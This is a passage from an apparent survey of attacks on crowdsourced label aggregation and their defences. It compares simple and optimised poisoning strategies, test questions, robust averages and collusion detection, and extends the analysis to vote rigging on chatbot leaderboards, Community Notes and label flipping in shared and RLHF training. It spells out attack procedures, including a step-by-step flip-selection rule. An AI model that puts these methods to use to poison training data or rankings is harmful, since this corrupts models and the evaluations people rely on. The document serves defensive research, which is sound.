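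This can't explain the results for six of the eight aggregators, where λ was 0 and the optimised attack had no reward for avoiding detection. It isn't convincing for the other two either. In the attack on Sentiment, for example, nine malicious workers label 235 tweets each and cast about two votes on each target. If they answer wrongly and lose, each vote lowers its worker's α or β by about 1/118, which reduces the attacker's score by less than 0.02 points in total. If they win, the score rises by a full point with no reduction, because the aggregator then counts their answers as correct. An attacker with this score therefore has almost no reason to give up a target it could win.

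The researchers' tuning also counts against the explanation. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in the untargeted attack, and values between 0.9 and 1 did the most damage. In that test, at least, a strong reward for looking reliable made the attack more harmful.

In principle, an optimised attacker with the same items and targets could submit almost the same answers as the simple attacker, because the honest labels reveal most of the true labels. A perfect search would therefore do at least about as much damage. When the simple attack does more, the two attackers must have had different tasks, or the optimised attacker was maximising something other than the measured damage, or its search missed a good set of answers. All three may have happened here.

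The simple attack had 20 times as many targets as the optimised attack on both datasets. The researchers chose fewer targets for the optimised attack because it was more successful, but fewer targets also make the task easier against an aggregator that weights workers, because the malicious workers keep more influence. The simple attack therefore won at low shares despite its harder task, while the optimised attack may have won at high shares only because its task was easier. Accuracy on the targets is also a coarse measure when there are only five, since each target changes accuracy by 20 percentage points in a single run.

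The attackers also had different aims. The simple attacker always pushed towards the wrong label, while the optimised one tried to change whatever label the aggregator had given, even if that corrected a mistake. Corrections are most common on close items, which are almost the only ones an attacker can change with few workers, so corrections probably offset more of the damage when the attacker's share of workers was low. This would produce the reported pattern even if disguise did not weaken the attack, although nobody has tested this explanation.

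Finally, the search may have stopped too early. In the 2018 method, the slope of the score is almost zero on items that the honest workers have settled, so the search is barely steered towards wrong answers there, even if several trusted workers could overturn the label together. The simple attacker votes against every target, including these. Where λ is 0, a search that holds the workers' weights fixed also gains no score from correct answers on the other items, so its workers may have ended up with less influence than the simple attacker's.

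The study is therefore good evidence that a disguised simple attack can corrupt a chosen set of items under the Dawid-Skene model, but weak evidence that this attack does more damage than an optimised one with the same targets and number of labels.

### Fairer tests and newer ones

Fang and colleagues made a fairer comparison for numerical answers by giving the simple and optimised attackers the same targets, number of ratings per target and permitted range. The optimised attack did more damage whenever the attacker could see all the honest ratings, and usually did when the attacker could see only some.

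However, the malicious workers rated only the targets, as in the targeted trivia test by Miao and colleagues. They could therefore gain weight only by giving up on some targets, which the simple rules never did. In the 2020 study, the simple attacker gained weight by answering the other items correctly, without giving up on any target. This difference may explain why the simple attack did so well in that study. Testing both attackers with the same targets and the same extra items would settle the question.

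Later work has not run that test. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker see every label and know that the aggregator was the Dawid-Skene model, SubPac beat random and always-wrong answers on all four datasets. Its lead grew as the share of the dataset each malicious worker labelled rose from 10% to 40%. Neither simple attack used disguise. The 2024 experiments by Zheng and colleagues included a stronger simple attack, but on numerical answers with noise added for privacy.

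All these comparisons also combine two advantages of the optimised attacker, who can see the honest labels and can run a search that uses them. The earlier ten-item example separates the two. The malicious workers changed 1.7 final labels on average by attacking four random items, four by attacking the items with split votes, and five by also running the aggregator to find one more item they could win. About 70% of the improvement came from reading the honest labels and following an obvious rule. The share could be quite different in real data, but the example suggests that an attacker who can read the labels may not need much optimisation.

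### When each kind of attack is worth using

The table lists the conditions under which a simple attack comes close to or beats an optimised one. "Measured" results come from experiments, "calculated" results follow from a simplified model, and "conjectured" results are reasonable guesses.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator is majority vote | No answers do more damage than wrong ones once the items are assigned | Calculated |
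| Each item has few labels | Simple attacks did more damage on Product than on Sentiment | Measured |
| | The gap between simple and optimised attacks is therefore smaller | Conjectured |
| Many workers are malicious | The always-wrong attack alone reduced accuracy to zero after 40% to 50% | Measured |
| The attacker has a few chosen targets | Correct answers elsewhere give the wrong ones more weight | Calculated |
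| | The simple attack did more damage when few workers were malicious | Measured, but with unequal tasks |
| The attacker guesses the aggregator wrongly and sees few labels | The 2018 optimised attack did no better than always-wrong answers on Temp, and worse on Product | Measured |

These conditions can conflict. Choosing a few targets helps a simple attacker against an aggregator that weights workers, but does not change the number of votes needed under majority vote. An attacker who does not know which aggregator is in use therefore cannot tell whether to use labels for disguise. If a job has three labels per item, the attacker could avoid this problem by putting four malicious workers on each target. They would always win under majority vote, and would usually win under a weighted vote too if they also answered enough other items correctly.

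Optimisation has the best case under a different set of conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator weights workers, few are malicious, and the attacker knows the aggregator and the honest labels | Optimised attacks beat random and always-wrong answers in the tests of Miao and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues | Measured, against undisguised attacks only |
| The attacker wants to corrupt as many items as possible | Accuracy fell to zero at a lower malicious share for all eight aggregators | Measured, with possibly unequal numbers of labels |
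| Only a few votes are close | An attacker who puts its wrong answers on the close items changes more labels than one who chooses at random | Calculated |
| Workers can choose their items | SubPac, which chooses them, beat the 2018 attack, which does not | Measured |
| | The choice of items is the main reason | Conjectured |
| Malicious workers label only the targets | The search can give up some targets to gain weight on the rest | Measured for numbers and trivia answers |

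The first condition is the best supported, but it is hard to meet. On many platforms, reading the honest labels in time is probably harder than recruiting a few more workers. If so, an attacker might do more damage by putting its effort into extra accounts that follow a simple rule, but none of these experiments measured that trade-off.

### A comparison with linear classifiers

Poisoning label aggregation is analogous to poisoning a classifier's training data. An attacker can spoil a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, by adding misleading examples to that data. The usual optimised attack is again bi-level. The attacker adjusts an example, retrains the classifier to measure the damage, and repeats.

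In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning a linear classifier requires bilevel optimisation. Their attack takes less computation. It creates an example that looks typical of one class and labels it as another. It never retrains the classifier, and it requires only examples similar to the real training data, not the data itself.

The simple attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of photographs, using two kinds of linear classifier. It did about as much damage as the bi-level attacks, and sometimes more, in much less time. The simple attack created 100 poisoned digits in about 11 seconds, while the bi-level attacks took two to eight minutes. For one classifier trained on photographs, the bi-level attack took between 1.8 and 4.9 hours to create 75 examples, and the simple attack took less than 10 seconds.

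The simple attack still involves some optimisation, since it searches for the point where examples of a class are most densely packed, but the problem has one level instead of two. In label aggregation, the nearest counterpart to a linear classifier is majority vote, where the attacker can also work out a good attack without running the aggregator repeatedly. The Dawid-Skene model is less like a linear classifier in this respect, because one answer can change a worker's weight on every other item. Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers to future work.

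*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports experiments in which an attacker can flip a limited number of training labels for logistic regression, a linear classifier and one of the two classifiers in the earlier study. Choosing the flips by their effect on training did substantially more damage than flipping the same number at random. The selection rule is simple and greedy, but in the study's main setting it is provably the best available at each training step. Here, too, most of the attacker's advantage may come from knowing which labels matter, with little need for an elaborate search.

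## How defences change which attack works

Weighting workers is itself a defence, because the aggregator can discount anyone who keeps contradicting the rest. Disguised and optimised attacks evade this by agreeing with honest workers on most items. A platform can also check workers against known answers, collect more labels, limit the effect of unusual answers, or look for workers who agree with one another too often. Some of these defences mainly stop simple attacks, while others also limit optimised ones.

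### Test questions

Test questions are ordinary-looking items whose correct answers the platform already knows. The platform mixes a few into each worker's items and rejects workers who get too many wrong. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe this as the most widely used form of quality control in paid crowdsourcing.

The table shows how often different workers would pass a test of ten questions with two possible labels, if passing takes seven right answers.

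| Worker | Accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 17% |
| Disguised, wrong on 40% of items | 60% | 38% |
| Honest | 80% | 88% |
| Disguised, wrong on 10% of items | 90% | 99% |

The test excludes all the always-wrong workers and most of the random ones. It also gives the aggregator evidence about which group of workers is honest, which the labels alone cannot provide. In the simplified loop, four always-wrong workers alongside five honest ones made every final label wrong. If the loop used the test results, in which those four failed every question, it would give them negative weights from the start.

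A worker who lies on only 10% of items scores higher on the test than an honest worker who is right 80% of the time, so any pass mark that excludes the liar also excludes the honest worker.

Chen and colleagues checked how SubPac's two malicious workers would do on ten randomly chosen test items. Each malicious worker labelled as many items as the average honest worker.

| Dataset | Average score, SubPac's workers | Average score, honest workers |
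|---|---|---|
| Temp | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| rte | 0.741 | 0.835 |
| Sentiment | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| Product | 0.905 | 0.786 |

As Chen and colleagues write, the malicious workers did better than the honest ones on average, but only slightly (0.817 against 0.814 over all four datasets). On Temp and rte, the malicious workers scored about nine points lower.

A nine-point gap is still too small to detect reliably with ten questions. If every worker on Temp had the average accuracy of their group, a malicious worker would get at least seven questions right 79% of the time, compared with 94% for an honest one.

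Real test questions may be even easier for these workers. SubPac's workers have most to gain by lying on items that divide honest workers. A random sample can include such items, but Checco and colleagues recommend test questions with one clear answer, which would exclude those items.

In the same experiment, workers following the 2018 attack of Miao and colleagues scored much lower than honest ones, as did random and always-wrong workers. The Dawid-Skene model, however, had rated the workers in that attack above honest ones. Part of the reason may be that the model counts the attackers' answer as correct whenever they overturn a label, whereas test questions are scored against known answers. Test questions may therefore catch some optimised attacks that the aggregator's estimates miss.

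Test questions lose their value if workers can recognise them. Writing the answers is expensive, so platforms keep the set small and show the same questions to many people. Checco and colleagues found that workers who share information about the questions they have seen can work out which ones are probably tests. In a simulation based on the records of 230 workers, colluding workers saved about half their time and still stayed above the 70% pass mark.

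That simulation assumed every worker took part. If only a tenth did, they would save almost no time. An attacker who did recognise the test questions could have workers answer those correctly and every other question wrongly, and the workers would pass. The aggregator might still give those workers less weight, which is a good reason to use test questions together with reliability weighting.

Using more test questions would make them harder to recognise, but Checco and colleagues calculate that raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. This assumes that workers earn the minimum wage and that the experts who write the answers cost over four times as much.

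### More labels per item

Collecting more labels per item made every aggregator more accurate when Tahmasebian and colleagues tested it with 20% malicious workers. With more labels, any attacker needs more votes, and there are few items with the close votes that optimised attacks rely on. If honest workers are right 80% of the time, the vote is close on 48% of items with three labels each, but on only about 1% of items with 20.

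Twenty labels also cost nearly seven times as much as three, so platforms have a reason to avoid buying labels they don't need. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies which repeat labels are probably redundant, so that a platform can cancel them after assigning them.

Savings of this kind could help an attacker. If a platform cancelled the third label whenever the first two agreed, two malicious workers who answered first with the same label would decide the item before any honest worker saw it.

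### Robust averages and influential workers

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences for numerical answers. In the first, the platform sorts an item's ratings and divides them into groups (four or five in the experiments). It takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of these averages as the result. It then updates the workers' weights as CRH does and repeats the process. The platform does not need to know how many workers are malicious, or whether there is an attack.

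Suppose eight honest workers rate a text −80, −10, −5, 0, 0, 5, 10 and 80, which averages 0. Two malicious workers then both answer 80, raising the unweighted average to 16. If the defence instead splits the ten answers, in that order, into five groups of two, the group averages are −45, −2.5, 2.5, 45 and 80, and their median is only 2.5.

If the malicious workers both answer 10 instead, the median is still 2.5. An extreme answer therefore shifts the result no further than a moderate one here, while a moderate answer is closer to the result and so gives the worker a higher weight. The defence removes the advantage of the maximum-value attack, in which every malicious worker gives the highest honest rating, but it does not discourage malicious workers from disguising themselves.

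In the second defence, the platform measures how much the results change when it leaves out each worker in turn, removes the workers with the largest effect, and runs CRH on the rest. It has to know that it is under attack and how many workers are malicious, but not which items they are targeting.

Few platforms would know how many of their workers are attackers. If the estimate is too high, the platform loses honest workers, possibly including some of the best, because reliable workers have the most weight. If it is too low, some attackers stay. A coordinated group may also be hard to find by leaving out one worker at a time, because the remaining attackers can keep the result from changing.

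In the experiments, both defences reduced the error caused by the maximum-value and optimised attacks. Removing workers reduced it more than the median defence did, but that method was given the number of attackers. With 30% malicious workers on Weather, a dataset of temperature forecasts, the error under the median defence was still 14.57 squared degrees for the attack on CRH, which means the results were typically almost 4 degrees off.

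The optimised attacks in these tests targeted undefended versions of CRH or the Gaussian truth model. An attacker who knew about the defence could run the search against it instead, and might do more damage. The experiments therefore show that the defences help against an attacker who does not expect them.

### Workers who agree too often

An attacker who controls several workers usually needs them to give the same wrong answers on the same items, and a platform can look for this pattern. Two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). Two malicious workers who share all their mistakes can also be right 80% of the time, but they agree on every item.

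Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, built a method on this difference. If two workers have error rates e₁ and e₂, the probability that they agree is

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c

where c is the covariance of their errors. It is zero if the workers err independently and positive if they tend to be wrong on the same items. For the two malicious workers above, c is (1 − 0.68)/2 = 0.16.

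The platform can count how often each pair of workers agrees, but it does not know the workers' error rates or covariances. The method searches for error rates and covariances that fit the counts, such that more than half of the workers have error rates below one half and zero covariance with every other worker. It can then take a weighted vote among only those workers.

Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that, with enough labels, this method recovers every worker's error rate even if the malicious workers collude perfectly. At least n/2 + 2 of the n workers must be ordinary, meaning that each has an error rate below one half that is the same for every item. If only half of the workers are ordinary, the two halves can swap roles without changing the agreement counts.

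In a simple attack, workers who are always wrong have zero covariance because their error rate never varies, but the method finds that this rate is 1 and can reverse their votes. Coordinated workers who are right on most items have low error rates, but the method detects them from their covariance.

The main drawback is the number of items that pairs of workers must share. If a platform assigns items at random, two average workers on Sentiment have about 55 tweets in common, while two on Product have only two or three pairs of listings. The guaranteed error also shrinks only with the eighth root of the number of shared items, so halving it takes 256 times as many.

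Honest workers do not fully meet the assumption either, because some items are harder than others. If they are right on 90% of the easier two thirds of items and 60% of the rest, their errors have a covariance of 0.02. That is far below the 0.16 of perfect colluders, but it makes more careful colluders somewhat harder to detect. Honest workers who all take their answers from the same language model could also look like colluders.

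Suppose one malicious worker, acting alone, lies on 1% of items and labels the rest correctly. Its errors have no covariance with those of ordinary workers, so the method correctly estimates its accuracy at 99%. As calculated earlier, a worker with that estimated accuracy can overrule three honest workers, so the attacker's false labels are still accepted on the items it targets. The theorem's guarantee of accurate reliability estimates therefore does not prevent this attack.

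*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) covers jobs in which many pairs of workers share no items. When there are two possible labels, it defines a worker's skill as 2p − 1, where p is the worker's accuracy. If two workers err independently, the expected correlation between their answers is the product of their skills, so dividing that correlation by one worker's skill gives an estimate of the other's.

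Each worker gets one such estimate from every partner (another worker whose correlation with them the method uses). The method discards the F highest and F lowest estimates and averages the rest, repeating this for all workers until the estimates converge. If at most F partners are malicious, they cannot push the average outside the range of the honest partners' estimates. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that, with random assignment, the method can tolerate about 16% malicious workers. This figure comes from a formula for very large crowds, so it is a rough guide for a crowd of a hundred.

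They also added malicious workers to 17 real datasets, and their method did best on 16. On some of the larger ones, including Temp and rte, it tolerated roughly half of the workers being malicious. Without attackers, other aggregators were more accurate on some datasets, so a platform may give up some accuracy for this protection.

In their simulations, the most damaging workers answered some items correctly, but fewer than half. Their answers depended strongly on one another's, and they shared items with many other workers. Always answering wrongly was therefore not the most damaging strategy, even among simple ones. Traganitis and Giannakis likewise use correlations between workers' answers to look for coordinated adversaries.

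### Limits that hold for every strategy

A defence that survives many attacks in experiments might still fail against a cleverer one. A worst-case theorem limits the damage from every possible set of malicious labels. Always-wrong, random, disguised and optimised attacks each produce such a set, so the limit applies to all of them, however well the attacker optimises.

Jagabathula and colleagues prove such a limit for the hard-penalty vote. This method spreads responsibility for disputed labels as evenly as possible over the workers who gave them, then uses the label from the worker responsible for fewer.

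Suppose 50 honest workers each label six items correctly, giving each of 100 items three correct labels. Four malicious workers then each label all 100 items wrongly. Majority vote gets every item wrong, and so does the Dawid-Skene model if it starts from majority vote. Under the hard-penalty vote, the four malicious workers share responsibility for 100 wrong answers, one per item, which comes to 25 each. The honest workers share responsibility for the 100 correct answers, or two each, so the vote gets every item right.

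The theorem covers k malicious workers who know all the honest labels and can choose any items and answers. It assumes that honest workers never err and that each item has at least one honest label. Spread the responsibility for the honest labels as evenly as possible, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the number of items for which each honest worker is responsible, from largest to smallest. Then no strategy can corrupt more than

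d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂ₖ

items. In the example, every d is 2, so four malicious workers can corrupt at most 16 of the 100 items. If no more than one of them ever gives a correct answer, the sum stops at dₖ and the limit is 8. Disguise therefore doubles the guaranteed limit here, although Jagabathula and colleagues suspect that the lower limit holds for every strategy and that their proof is just not tight enough to show it.

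The assumption about honest workers is a serious restriction. In an extended version of the theorem, each honest worker who makes mistakes adds another term to the sum. Almost all real workers make mistakes, and once the sum includes a term for each of them, the limit is no lower than the total number of items. The method can also be unfair to honest workers who label many items, since they are more likely to be responsible for disputed ones.

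No aggregator can prevent all damage. If one honest and one malicious worker disagree about an item, and nothing else distinguishes them, any aggregator can only guess. An attacker can create this situation on a larger scale by making its workers' answers mirror those of selected honest workers. Jagabathula and colleagues show that if each item has r honest labels, k malicious workers can always corrupt at least about k/(2r) items. Their proof assumes that the aggregator has no outside information about workers or items, which test questions provide.

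Some simple attacks can also defeat a sophisticated defence. On three real datasets, Jagabathula and colleagues found that between 9% and 30% of workers gave the same label to every item. They derive the conditions under which their other method, the soft-penalty vote, penalises such workers more than honest ones, which require honest workers to be right more often than the repeated label is. On Product, about 88% of pairs are different products and honest workers are right about 80% of the time. Workers who always answered "different" would therefore tend to get lower penalties than honest ones, however few there were.

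### Testing a defence against disguise

Some recent defences have been tested only on mild problems, such as the careless workers whom Rizoiu and colleagues (2026) filtered out and the random labels that Wullschleger and colleagues (2026) added to Dopanim. A disguised worker who labelled most items correctly would easily pass a filter based on agreement with the majority.

Whether the attacker knows the defence also matters. In a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), an expert who had seen the tests built an agent that passed them.

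Always-wrong and random workers fail even a short set of test questions, so a platform that has tried its defence only on them has not tested it against attackers who pass as reliable workers. A more demanding trial would include malicious workers who answer most items correctly and coordinate wrong answers on a few targets. It would also include an attacker who optimises the attack against the aggregator with its defence in place. The trial should measure accuracy on the targets separately, because overall accuracy can rise while every target is wrong.

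## Simple and informed attacks on pairwise votes and model training

Some systems combine many people's contributions without choosing a label for each item. Leaderboards turn votes between pairs of chatbots into a ranking, social media platforms use ratings to decide which fact-checking notes to show, and some machine learning systems average updates from many workers to train one model. Most attack experiments on these systems date from 2025 and 2026, later than those on crowd labelling.

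### How pairwise votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

The 400 comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible and ranks the models by score.

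Because the rating model fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose A has beaten C in 6 of 10 votes, B has beaten C in 7 of 10, and A and B have never been compared. The fitted scores put A 70 points above C and B 147 points above C. If C then wins two more votes against B, B's lead over C falls to 58 points, and A overtakes B without taking part in either vote.

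As with majority vote, every vote counts equally, whoever casts it, so an attacker gains no extra weight by voting honestly. But the vote that helps the attacker most is harder to identify, because the effect of a vote between two other models depends on the rest of the ranking.

### Voting for a favourite or using every vote

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. The simple attacker votes for a favoured model whenever it appears and skips all other comparisons. The informed attacker uses every comparison, choosing the vote that would most help the favourite catch up with the model just above it.

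The table shows the average gain for favourites that started at an average rank of 92. Each comparison involves two of the 129 models, so the simple attacker votes in only about 1.6% of comparisons.

| Comparisons seen | Votes cast by the simple attacker | Places gained by the simple attack | Places gained by the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 80 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | about 310 | 5 | 10 |
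| 50,000 | about 780 | 13 | 22 |

The informed attack gains more from the same number of comparisons, but it uses far more votes. To rise five places, it needs about 5,000 comparisons and can vote in all of them. The simple attack needs 20,000 comparisons but only about 310 votes. Which is easier to carry out depends on whether the platform limits comparisons or checks votes.

Gains were smaller for 22 other models, most of them higher in the ranking. These models rose about one place under the simple attack and two under the informed one.

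The informed attacker does not need to see the honest votes. After 50,000 comparisons, the attack had raised the favoured model 22 places using the full voting history and 21 using only the published scores. The history mattered more in a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the informed attacker also had to work out which models had written the answers. There, the favoured model rose about five places with the history and about three without it. The simple attack raised it about two places, even though the researchers assumed that the attacker always recognised the favoured model.

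### A better simple rule

The simple attacker in these tests wastes over 98% of the comparisons it sees. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule that uses every comparison. The attacker votes for the favourite when it appears and otherwise for the worse answer, which amounts to an always-wrong attack on the other models. They compared this rule with an informed attack that recalculates the ratings before each vote. Each attack could add at most 10,000 votes to a set of about 100,000, and the researchers tried each of the 55 models as the favourite.

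| | Informed attack | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that could rise more than 10 places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that could move into the top five | 8 | 15 |
| Models the attacker must recognise | All | Only the favourite |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the search overall and better near the top of the ranking. As in crowd labelling, a perfect search would never do worse than a simple rule. This search picks each vote for its immediate effect on the favourite's score, but the favourite's rank also depends on the scores of the models just above it. Min and colleagues found that trying to close the gap to the next model worked better than trying to raise the favourite's score, which may partly explain the result.

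The advantage that Min and colleagues measured may therefore come more from using every vote than from calculating the best one.

Someone who could choose exactly which votes to change would need very few. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of votes was enough, which is one or two in 50,000. This tests how fragile the ranking is. No ordinary voter could do it, because voters cannot delete other people's votes or choose which models they compare. A change this small can alter the top rank only if the leading models are almost tied.

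Voters choose their prompts, however, so an attacker can promote a favourite model using only honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding honest votes on prompts in a language in which the favourite did unusually well, and some models rose by as many as 15 places. In crowd labelling, by contrast, labelling an item correctly cannot help make its final label wrong.

### Votes needed and defences

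*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes the simple attack needs if the attacker recognises the favoured model 95% of the time. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took 163 to 3,125 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, and the attacker had to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast them. The lowest-ranked model needed 381 votes and 24,000 comparisons to rise four places, partly because it had fewer honest votes to overcome.

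The same study calculates that, without any defences, an attacker's main expense would be a one-time payment of about $440 for a tool to recognise the model. Logins, limits on each account and CAPTCHAs all raise the price. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, was adding logins, and said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

Checks on voting patterns work less well against attackers who disguise themselves. One statistical test could identify attackers who voted at random on pairs without their favourite, but not those who followed the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing slightly altered scores made the second group detectable too, but made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues found that an informed attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes could reduce the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the attack's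 gain.

They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction from past results. At the strictest setting, this reduced the informed attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven, and the simple attack's from five to three. Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting how many comparisons a user can skip, which would hinder the simple attack more directly because that attack skips nearly all of them.

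### Ratings of fact-checking notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The algorithm tries to find notes that people with different views consider helpful. It models each rating as

overall average + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

and publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated bias is between −0.5 and 0.5. It also removes raters who agree with its decisions less than two thirds of the time. Like the Dawid-Skene loop, it therefore judges people by their agreement with its own output.

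In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The bad raters followed one of two fixed rules. Some marked down every helpful note and rated the rest honestly, without coordinating. Once these raters made up about 12% of the total, every note the algorithm published was unhelpful.

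Other attackers marked down helpful notes only if they leaned towards one side. These attackers had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of the targeted notes, and notes from the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, attackers could suppress 90% of the targeted notes by making up between 5% and 19% of raters.

A small number of bad raters is probably enough because a note has to pass a fixed threshold. They only need to lower its estimated helpfulness and don't have to outvote the honest raters. Targeting one side may take more bad raters, because they then look biased and the algorithm has a term that discounts bias. Under the Dawid-Skene model, by contrast, choosing a few targets makes an attack easier.

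Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rater filter, which removes most bad raters until they reach about 12% and then stops working. But the results hardly changed when they turned the filter off, so the filter's failure is more likely a symptom of the collapse than the cause.

The study's percentages apply to a simple attack rule. It did not test an optimised attack, which might need fewer raters. On the other hand, the simulated bad raters knew exactly how helpful each note was. Real ones would make mistakes, as would real workers trying to give the wrong label every time.

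### Flipping labels when workers train a shared model

Pairwise votes also serve as training data for language models. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) developed optimised ways to choose which of those votes to flip in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* covers label flipping when several workers train one classifier together.

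In this system, each worker uses its own labelled examples to calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change the model to reduce its errors. A server averages the gradients and updates the model. The server doesn't combine several labels for the same example, so a false label does harm only through the gradient it produces.

The attacker can change some of the labels on its own examples but not the examples themselves. It tries to turn the average gradient away from the honest one. In each round of training, it chooses the labels as follows.

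1. It calculates the gradient that the honest labels would give. For a linear classifier, this has a separate set of numbers for each possible label.
2. It gives each label a score for each example, by multiplying the example's features by that label's numbers and adding up the results.
3. It finds the highest-scoring label for each example and subtracts the score of the correct label. The difference measures how much harm the flip would do.
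4. It flips the examples with the largest differences, up to its limit.

Suppose a picture of a 3 scores 0.2 for the label 3, 0.5 for 8 and −0.1 for 5. The most harmful label is 8, which scores 0.3 more than 3. If the attacker can flip only one label and another picture has a difference of 0.4, the attacker flips that picture's label instead.

Sorting the examples is enough to find the best flips for one round, because the server takes a plain average and the effects of separate flips add up. This shortcut does not work for the Dawid-Skene model. Even with a plain average, the best flips for one round may not be the best for the whole training run.

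In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, flips chosen in this way did more damage than random ones. With the same total number of flips, an attacker also did more damage by choosing among many examples than by flipping most of the labels in a small set. An attacker on a labelling platform gets the same advantage from choosing its items.

The comparison with random flips favours the informed attack, because the informed attacker sees the model in every round, while the random attacker uses no information and spreads wrong labels over all the classes. A simple attacker who always relabelled one class as another might do better than random flipping, but the study did not test this.

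The attack also worked against two robust alternatives to averaging the workers' gradients, although it was not designed for them. One takes the median across workers of each number in the gradient, and the other drops the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. In tests with a small neural network, the chosen flips did more damage than random ones under both methods. They did almost as much damage as a well-known attack in which malicious workers can send any gradient they like.

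One likely reason is that the malicious gradients come from real examples with permitted labels, so they look much like honest ones. In the main tests, their average size was within 3% of the honest average. Some of the damage is less surprising, because the tests flipped up to 45% of labels, and dropping 10% from each end cannot remove that many malicious contributions.

### What carries over from crowd labelling

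As with majority vote, disguise does not increase an attacker's influence on Bradley-Terry rankings or plain averages. Its only possible benefit to the attacker is getting past fraud checks.

Attackers can get information much more easily from a leaderboard than from a paid labelling platform, where honest labels are usually private. Leaderboards publish their scores, and in the larger simulation by Min and colleagues, these scores were nearly as useful as the full voting history. The attack on shared training is closer to the full-knowledge attacks on labelling, since it assumes access that few outsiders would have.

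Test questions transfer poorly from labelling to pairwise votes, because a platform can't mark a preference between two good answers as right or wrong. It could include pairs in which one answer is plainly bad, but an attacker could easily get those right.

Four malicious labels can overturn a majority vote on a Product item whether the dataset has 100 items or 8,000, because only the labels on that item count. On a leaderboard, however, all the votes feed into one ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of malicious votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. An attack that takes 2,000 malicious votes on a leaderboard with 100,000 votes would therefore take about 100,000 on one with 5 million.
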